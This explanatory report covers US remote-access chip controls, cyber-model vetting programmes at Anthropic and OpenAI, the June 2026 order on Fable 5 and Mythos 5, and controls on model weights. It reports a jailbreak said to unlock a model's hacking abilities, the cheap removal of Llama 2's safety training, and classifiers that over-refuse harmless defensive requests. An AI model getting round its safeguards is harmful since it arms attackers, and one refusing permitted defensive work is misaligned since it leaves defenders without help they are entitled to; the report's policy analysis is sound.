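The company register gives the neocloud's legal name, directors and date of formation. The seller calls the neocloud on a number it found independently, not the one on the order form, and confirms that the person who signed was authorized to do so. It also checks the names of the neocloud, its directors and its owners against government blacklists. This check can miss a blacklisted company's subsidiary, which may not appear on any list. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to extend its restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, but then suspended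 it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

The seller next checks who owns the Finnish company. Its parent is a Dutch holding company, 70% owned by the founders and 30% by a Chinese investment fund. The ultimate parent is Dutch, but the fund might have the right to appoint the chief executive or veto large contracts, so the seller should ask for the shareholders' agreement. Holland & Knight read BIS's test for tenants as covering control as well as ownership. It makes sense to apply the same standard to the data centre itself and to check its past owners, since BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule by restructuring.

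When the seller traces the money for the chips, it finds that a software company in Singapore has prepaid 60% of the price. If that company got the money from a Chinese client, BIS might regard the client as the purchaser. BIS says its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the purchaser, "directly or indirectly", or used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

The neocloud then says that a bank will rent 700 of the chips, a university 500 and the Singapore company the remaining 800. All three have owners in unlisted countries. But the seller asks what the Singapore company does and learns that it trains models for a Chinese app developer, so its 800 chips count towards the threshold. At 36,000 TPP each, they come to 28.8 million TPP, more than twice the threshold, and the seller needs a licence. The majority-use test in the 2023 rule would not have covered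 this tenant, because 800 chips are only 40% of the order.

The contract describes the Singapore company's intended workload as "data processing", but the company has asked for all 800 chips on one fast network, running without a break for four months, which looks much more like training a model. Establishing the real workload wouldn't remove the need for a licence, because the threshold covers running models as well as training them. But it would show whether the tenant is being honest, and BIS will need the information to judge the application. If a tenant claims the exemption for recommender systems, the seller should ask what the chips will do at night or when demand is low, because the exemption applies only to chips used solely for recommending.

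Finally, the seller compares the order with the site. At about 14 kilowatts for each server of eight B200s, 2,000 chips need about 3.6 megawatts before cooling. If the Finnish site has only two megawatts, at least 40% of the chips will have to sit in storage or go somewhere else. The seller should ask for the address of any second site and whether a network links it to the first. It should also ask who can enter the building and who keeps the list of serial numbers.

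A neocloud may refuse to name its tenants because it fears a server maker will pass the list to competitors. The contract can restrict who sees the names, or both sides can appoint an auditor to examine them. Either way, the seller still has to keep a record it can show to BIS.

Few sales need all this work. A university that buys eight H100s acquires about 1% of the threshold, and confirming its identity, purpose and address should normally be enough. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold to spare customers like this one. A seller that sends every buyer the same 40-page questionnaire will mostly lose small buyers, who lack the staff to complete it.

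### First effects

Companies began reacting before the rule appeared. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, but dropped the deal in early November because US officials were uneasy about it. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before the government acted. Announcing a threshold in advance gives buyers a reason to hurry, although here they still need a licence to keep using more than the limit after February.

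After the rule came out, lenders paused loans for several Asian data centres with Chinese tenants. According to ChinaTalk, the Financial Times reported that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung had also begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. The rule's stricter terms for chip designers explain the pause. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually. If it does, many of these delays will have been wrongful but temporary refusals.

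It is too early to measure how much computing power Chinese developers have lost. ChinaTalk modelled how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of frontier computing power because of the rule. In its model, each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay them by five to six months.

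Nobody yet knows how much the rule will stop. ChinaTalk supports the rule, calls its own figures illustrative, and attributes about half of the spread in its results to this uncertainty. One possible gap is the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Such a company could use chips both to recommend videos and to train models, and the two uses would look much the same from outside the data centre. ChinaTalk's model also measures only computing power, and Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of it by copying methods or training on the outputs of American models.

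### Objections and replies

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. The agency had long advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates this position to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly let the agency control remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law.

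BIS replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA (2026). The argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because the chip crosses a border, the exporter knows what it is for, and governments have long restricted goods by intended use. It is weaker for chips already abroad, where BIS treats a switch to a forbidden use as a "transfer" that needs permission, even if the chip stays in the same rack and only the tenant changes. The failed attempt to pass a law doesn't settle whether BIS already has the authority, because an agency may ask for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit.

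BIS has caused more resentment by now claiming that its 2023 rule always covered Chinese companies that were the main remote users of a data centre. It says that anyone who broke the rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable". A data centre that openly rented most of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024, relying on the agency's published advice about cloud computing, must now either report rentals it thought were lawful or risk an investigation.

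BIS has a stronger case where the Chinese company effectively bought the hardware. The phrase "for an entity" naturally covers a purchase made on someone's behalf, and Apex's prepayments to Megaspeed may have amounted to such a purchase. BIS could have limited its claim to arrangements like that and waited until November 2026 to apply the new threshold to ordinary rentals. That would have given honest operators less reason to hide their records.

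Companies also don't know how to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case but has not said what it will consider under the data-centre control. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data centre's licence would lift. BIS must answer these questions, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

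Case-by-case review lets BIS consider details no formula would capture, and companies can ask for changes until public comments close on 19 January 2027. But existing data centres must have their licences only four weeks later, and BIS has become slower at processing applications in recent years. A large operator can pay lawyers and wait, but a small neocloud with one hesitant lender may not survive the delay. BIS could help by publishing its criteria and letting applicants keep operating at their current level until it decides.

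Host countries may lose investment whatever BIS decides about individual tenants. Johor is the most exposed, since three sites there hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that the research group Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. The five-country requirement also burdens Malaysian or Brazilian companies with no Chinese customers. According to The Tech Portal, Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, though it also stood to lose sales.

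These countries can improve their position under the rule, because BIS will consider how effective their export controls are and how well they cooperate on enforcement. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Such records would have made it easier to compare Megaspeed's imports with its sites. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls, so Malaysia has reason to act even if it resents the policy. The rule does not specify how much improvement would remove a country from the list.

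A deeper objection is that nationality is a poor guide to risk. A data centre needs a licence if a Chinese retailer rents 800 H100s from it to forecast demand for shoes. An American company with a hidden Chinese principal can receive chips in Singapore without a licence if it conceals its real customers. A Chinese developer may need permission to use a chip in Johor but not an identical one in Virginia. A test based on headquarters will therefore wrongly refuse some customers and wrongly admit others, even if everyone applies it correctly.

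Defenders can reply that the government is more concerned with what Chinese companies as a group can train than with the honesty of any one of them. A government can also pressure a company based in its territory, whatever the company intends. And a headquarters is easy to check, but nobody can reliably predict what a tenant will do with 10,000 chips. These are good reasons to examine some buyers more closely, but they don't justify skipping the check on others. The exemption for American recipients would be safer if it applied only after the exporter had traced their owners, funders and tenants, as the seller did with the Finnish neocloud.

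## Vetting users of restricted models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can see every request, but a request often doesn't show what the user will do with the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find flaws in some code. The person may intend to repair the code or break into a system that runs it. A developer that judges only the wording of a request must either help some attackers or refuse some defenders.

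Two proposals from 2025 would have developers consider who the user is. Wybitul argued in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that only verified users should get answers that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity in its report *Asymmetry by Design*. The report described three approaches, each stricter than the last: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Even the strictest gave priority to defenders, so that they could prepare before attackers got similar models.

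Without vetting, developers have to screen everyone in the same way. They use classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers on its public model Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Such strict settings especially hinder cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them met high refusal rates across the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that staff at the AI company Hugging Face could not use frontier models while responding to a security incident. Vetting lets a developer relax the classifiers for people it has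 checked while keeping them strict for everyone else.

### Checking a user step by step

A five-person penetration testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission to find weak points, might want a model that will write exploits, the code used to attack a system through a flaw. The model's developer has to establish the firm's identity, profession and purpose, make sure its account is secure, log its requests, and review the decision to admit it.

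Identity is the easiest part of an application to check. Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). An individual must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by an outside company, Persona, after which OpenAI decides whether the applicant is suitable. But a passport or registration number doesn't show whether the applicant is secretly acting for someone else. For access to the most dangerous functions, the developer should also ask who owns the firm and who pays for its work.

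The firm can prove to Anthropic that it does security testing with a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers public registries that it can check itself, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

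Certificates prove skill, which a criminal may also have. A CVE credit is somewhat better evidence of honesty, because the firm has helped make at least one flaw public, though it could still be keeping others secret.

Purpose is harder to verify. An in-house team tests its employer's systems, and Anthropic asks it to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test beforehand. An outside firm may test a different client's systems every week, and the AI developer can't easily tell whether each client has agreed to the test. Anthropic therefore approves firms first for work on their own systems and requires a separate application for each service they sell to clients. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. OpenAI forbids any use for customers under its ordinary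 programme and sends firms that serve customers to a partner scheme. These rules guard against an approved firm passing the model's help to clients that nobody has checked.

Someone who steals an honest firm's password could misuse the model. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore want logins that resist phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to trick people into revealing passwords. Anthropic's two higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. The developer can enforce some account rules itself. For example, a customer's workspace on Anthropic's console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and OpenAI's most restricted model by default accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. For other rules, such as the background checks, the developer has to trust the firm to comply unless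 it audits the firm.

Logging lets the developer notice when a user's conduct doesn't match their application for access. Anthropic requires users to let it keep their data for monitoring, but organisations already exempt from this requirement for its strongest models can still join. OpenAI treats zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of requests, as a separate permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that OpenAI may restrict such arrangements for its more permissive models, especially when customers come through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about them.

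An exemption from logging makes sense for a bank that cannot share confidential code, but it also removes much of the evidence the developer would need to discover a mistake. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which may resolve the conflict if the customer cannot delete or alter the records before anyone reviews them.

Human review is the slowest part of the process. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its lowest tier in two days and to its middle tier in two weeks, but high demand has made middle-tier applications take longer. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

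OpenAI was much less forgiving in August 2026, when it told applicants to Daybreak, the suite that now includes its trusted-access programme, that they could neither retry nor appeal a failed check. Its support staff could not override or explain a result. At the same time, OpenAI was removing some individuals' access because of a technical fault in its verification process, and it invited them to reapply under its current requirements. A company whose checks can go wrong should have someone review refusals.

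OpenAI does not expect its checks to stop everyone. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes them as one safeguard among several that together reduce misuse.

### How the two programmes grew

OpenAI began by giving many users modest permissions. In February 2026, users who verified their identity through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme faced fewer refusals, and a smaller group could request an invitation to use more permissive models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI added tiers with stricter verification, the highest of which offered a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

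Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was at first not much more skilled than the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company had trained it mainly to refuse less. The next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also had extra training in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI released it in August, when the company divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By November there was a GPT-6 Cyber, and even organisations with Red access need separate approval to use it.

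Anthropic instead began by giving its strongest model to a few organisations. Its Project Glasswing launched in April with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and added 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The new members included organisations in the power, water, health and communications sectors. Under a separate Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's less capable models refused fewer requests from security professionals. In October Anthropic divided this programme into three tiers, added its Mythos models to it, and moved Glasswing's members to the top tier.

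The table sets out the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI were offering at the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Entry conditions | Permitted work | Account rules | Data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Multi-factor login; keys replaced weekly. From 15 December, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption |
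| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations; up to 75 users | As above, plus proof of past testing or an established security programme | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, company devices | As above |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations; up to 25 users | Authority to test vital systems; review with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection | As above |
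| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity or business check; description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws and repairs | Individuals need a physical security key; organisations must keep customers out | Zero retention needs separate approval |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval for advanced work | Authorised security tests, controlled research on flaws | Single sign-on; GPT-6 Cyber also limits internet addresses | As above; zero retention generally needs an extra safety arrangement |

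Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier of each programme, although OpenAI says a few may have Red access as an exception. Anthropic's lowest tier includes its newest Mythos model, with limits on what the model will do. OpenAI's reduces refusals on several models, but GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable general model, keeps its ordinary safeguards.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often its models carry out the most sensitive requests for users in different tiers. The requests were for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, carried out 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0% for Red users.

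Blue access therefore barely helped with this kind of work. It was meant for other tasks. In an earlier demonstration, it let a verified user get a working example of a published flaw that the default model had refused to provide. But an independent researcher who must prove that a new flaw is exploitable may still need functions that are open only to organisations. A researcher or a criminal with enough money and patience might get those functions by forming a company.

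Passing a cybersecurity check does not give a user wider access in biology, because Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier of the programme. This makes sense, since a certificate in penetration testing is not evidence that someone works in a safe laboratory. OpenAI has also staggered the release of a life-sciences model, according to TechYes. A biology programme could copy the identity and account rules, but it would need different proof of profession and purpose, such as a laboratory's safety approval for a particular project.

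### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government began to decide who could use some of these models. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

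Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so collecting passports from every user would hardly have been reasonable. Mythos 5 had only a few partners, and Anthropic could feasibly have recorded each authorised user's nationality, which might have let some American defenders keep their access. A developer that restricts a model should plan for an order to remove one group of users at short notice.

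The government gave two reasons for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also said they had lost trust in the company. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said that Amazon and five other companies had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

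Anthropic gave a very different account of the jailbreak, saying that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones and one from a Chinese developer, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but some outside experts agreed with the company. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and thought they concerned prompts for defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

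If the eight tests were fair, Amazon's finding was a weak reason to withdraw the model. The government may have known more than it disclosed, since officials were reportedly also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Even so, a ban on foreigners did not match the problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service would probably use a front company or a stolen account. The order kept those users out only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

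Commerce did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company by private letter that a licence is required. Commerce has often sent such letters about selling chips to particular Chinese buyers. But no earlier letter had covered every foreigner, and these models had faced no export restrictions before.

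On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Many of them belonged to Project Glasswing, according to Hiru News. Foreign employees of the listed institutions could use the model without a licence, but companies not on the list still needed one. The State of AI reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

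The exemption for foreign employees was sensible because it relied on employers that the government had already approved. It also made the original ban look cruder, since an engineer treated as a security risk on 25 June could be accepted as a trusted user on 27 June.

The government lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing.

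### Who should pick the users?

OpenAI had a milder version of the same dispute. Two White House offices asked it to release GPT-5.6 in stages, beginning with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Roytburg and Nolan report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that the government had to clear each customer first. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI did not name the approved organisations or describe what kinds they were (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*).

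The restrictions ended in early July. A White House official then told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had not given OpenAI clearance, because no company needs permission to release a model. Even if that is true in law, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice, because the Commerce Department had just forced a rival to withdraw two models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted part of the policy. In a post quoted by SmarterX, he wrote that a preview period for security testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". In a memo to staff quoted by The Decoder, he called customer-by-customer approval "not our preferred long term model".

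John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected to the secrecy of Anthropic's list. He told reporters that "no one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded", according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. An excluded company could not tell whether it had failed a security test, belonged to the wrong industry or lacked contacts in Washington, so it could not fix the problem or challenge the decision.

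Officials have some reason to keep the details private. Thieves could use a published list to choose which companies to attack for access to a powerful hacking model, and a full account of a jailbreak would help people repeat it. The government may also have intelligence about an applicant that the developer lacks. But none of this requires secret criteria. The Commerce Department could have published the conditions for approval, given each refused company a reason and let it appeal, without naming anyone on the list.

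Leaving developers to choose who gets access would not make the choice neutral, because a developer may find it easier to trust its business partners than a stranger. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners, for example, included Microsoft and Google, which also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Both were reasonable choices, because they maintain software that billions of people use.

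The developer can also judge a user's requests better than the government can, but the government is more able to identify a foreign intelligence front. The government could therefore warn developers about particular applicants, and developers could apply published rules to everyone else. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a clear and fair process.

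The US government still has a role in vetting now that the order has ended. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the government and gives no target time for a decision. Former Glasswing members did not need new approval for the models available in October, so their early selection still gives them an advantage over new applicants.

Coleman's complaint applies much less to the other tiers, whose conditions are now public. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also explained why the company might turn an organisation away. Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the model's abilities or a government might force the organisation to share them, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. Applicants can see what kinds of objection to expect, but not how much weight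 Anthropic gives to each.

### What the programmes have achieved

Counts of those admitted are incomplete. The June expansion should have brought Glasswing to about 200 organisations, but Hiru News put the number at about 100 later that month. Neither figure shows how many people used the model or how often. The number of organisations is also a poor measure of the protection they provide, since one maker of a popular operating system can protect more people than many small firms combined.

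The best-documented benefits come from OpenAI's staff. They used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. Google has fixed a serious one. They also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder greater control of a computer. These results are strong evidence that the model is useful for defence, but weaker evidence for the vetting programme, because OpenAI's employees did not have to pass it.

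There is less evidence from outside users. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said that in less than a day the model had finished work that earlier models had failed to complete after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it may not be typical. According to TechRound, OpenAI says its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, has helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws, but this figure doesn't show how many of the repairs depended on trusted access. Anthropic could run a better test using its queue for Red Team Access, by comparing how many serious flaws approved applicants and similar applicants still waiting had repaired over the same few months.

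Small organisations can now join more easily than they could in April. A hospital with two security staff can apply for Defense Access and may get an answer in two days, whereas Glasswing had only a few dozen places. The hospital must still set up phishing-resistant logins and replace its long-lived keys by 15 December. Cost is also an obstacle, though OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for organisations such as local governments and community banks.

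Many small organisations may do better without direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a model is riskiest when users can give it their own instructions, and much safer when they receive only a particular result. Since August, business customers have been able to use a separate tool in which Mythos scans their own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They can't use it to ask for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

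This approach needs less vetting because a dishonest customer has less to gain. It still needs some, because a list of flaws in code stolen from someone else would be valuable to an attacker.

Organisations without access to restricted models still benefit when Google repairs Chrome. But Google won't find mistakes in a hospital's own network settings or in an application that a town council commissioned ten years ago, so excluding small defenders matters most for systems like these.

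Foreign defenders have had the least reliable access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined Glasswing at the start of June, but the order cut off every foreign user ten days later. The first organisations to regain access were all American. In October Anthropic was still working with the American government to make more organisations eligible for its top tier, in the US and abroad.

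Anthropic's lower tiers have no general ban on foreigners, but the company's concern that some governments could compel access may count against applicants in those countries, whatever their own record. The concern is legitimate, but offering these applicants scans and repairs instead of direct use of the model would give their governments much less to take.

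## Deciding who may hold model weights

A developer can keep the weights and send customers only the model's output, such as answers or lists of flaws. But some customers need the weights, such as a defence ministry whose computers have no internet connection or a researcher studying the model's internal workings. The developer cannot recall a copy, so it has to finish vetting the recipient before the transfer. After that, it relies on the recipient to keep the weights secure.

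Stolen weights are valuable because a model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The model's safeguards are a small obstacle. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

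### How weights change hands

| Route | Who checks the recipient | What the check can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Nobody | Nothing; the developer can only test the model beforehand |
| Download after an application | The developer | A record of the first recipients, and some deterrence |
| Licence to a company or government | The developer, sometimes an export agency | A close look at owners, purpose and security, because recipients are few |
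| Hosting by a cloud provider | The developer checks the provider, which checks its own customers | Customers use the model without receiving the weights |
| Purchase of the developer | Competition authorities and, for foreign buyers, often a security review | Authorities can block the deal or attach conditions |
| Sale in a bankruptcy | A trustee or the company's managers, and a court | Mostly proof that the buyer can pay |

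Each additional holder of the weights makes a leak more likely. If every holder has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with ten holders and 64% with fifty. A developer should therefore limit the number of copies even among recipients it trusts.

Hosting limits how many parties hold the weights, since one cloud provider can serve thousands of customers from a few well-guarded sites. But the provider also becomes a target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the breaches at leading AI companies.

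In a takeover, the buyer gets the weights without applying for them. It also gets the research knowledge behind them, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes as spread across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can pass on part of this knowledge in a short conversation, so a bidder may learn valuable secrets while inspecting the company and then decide not to buy it. The seller can reduce this risk by letting bidders test the model through an API and having an independent expert examine the rest.

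In the United States, a government committee can review foreign takeovers for security risks, and the president can block them. A purchase by an American company gets no such review unless someone discovers that a foreign party controls the buyer. A company that holds only a licensed copy of the weights can also change owners, so the licence should require the developer's consent before the new owner gets access. If the developer refuses, it can demand that the company delete the weights but cannot be sure that no copy remains.

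Bankruptcy is more dangerous, because a company that is running out of money may stop paying for security months before any sale. The people handling the sale then have a duty to creditors, which favours the highest bidder. A clause that cancels the licence on bankruptcy may not help, since American courts often refuse to enforce such clauses. The FCC failed to take back NextWave's spectrum licences after the company went bankrupt. A safer licence would let the developer suspend it as soon as the holder misses a security requirement, and would require the holder to delete the weights then, while it still has staff who can do it.

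### LLaMA and later gated releases

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. It considered applications case by case and allowed only non-commercial research. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online, where anyone could download them.

The LLaMA leak showed that Meta's approval process could do little to control who held the weights once one copy had leaked. Nobody has publicly established who leaked them, so it is unclear whether Meta approved the wrong person, approved too many people or relied on recipients with poor security.

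RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing reports about LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer leaked the Mistral model. Vetting the customer as a company would probably not have prevented this, because the problem was one employee's access to the file.

Meta did not try to select recipients so narrowly again. From July 2023 it offered Llama 2 to almost anyone who filled in a form and accepted a licence, including most businesses. A developer that uses a form like this learns who has agreed to its terms but screens out hardly anyone.

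Developers of biological models have tried other approaches. Academics can request the weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. They may use the weights only for non-commercial work and may not pass them on. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, published its weights but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. This limits what an unvetted user can do with the model at first, but a skilled user could train it further on the missing data.

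### The American control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included the first US export control on model weights. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the amount of training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability.

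The control did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less capable than the best published one. As open models improved, BIS would therefore have controlled fewer closed ones. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes a further exemption for companies that adapted a published model and kept the result private. The extra training could not exceed 10^25 operations or 10% of the total used for the model, whichever was higher. BIS believed that no model yet met the criteria for control.

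Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally have refused one unless the recipient's ultimate parent was based in the United States or one of the 18 exempt allies. Companies from those countries could store weights elsewhere without a licence if the site met security conditions and was not in an arms-embargoed country. An American developer could therefore have kept a model in its own data centre in Poland, but could not normally have sold the weights to a Polish bank.

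BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers produced abroad with controlled chips. Because nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, the claim covered almost every large closed model in the world. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would know about the claim or comply with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could support cyberattacks and help people without expertise build chemical or biological weapons. BIS also considered front companies and foreign subsidiaries an even greater problem for weights than for chips, because anyone who has copied a set of weights can send it anywhere in the world instantly. Limits on chips would also achieve less if a company that could not buy enough of them to train a frontier model could acquire a trained one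 instead.

The best argument against the control is that it restricted sharing weights with a few recipients but not publishing them for everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) states that nothing in its conditions for approved data centres prevents intentional publication. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to give a model to one Polish hospital, even though the developer could lawfully have published it openly. Defenders could reply that developers rarely publish their best closed models, because they earn money by selling access to them.

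Another weakness was comparing a closed model with open ones by their average benchmark scores. If an open model matched a closed one on average, BIS would have stopped controlling the closed model's weights, even if the closed model was much better at designing a pathogen.

According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, several prominent AI companies said the wider rule impeded American business without addressing the security concerns, while others supported it.

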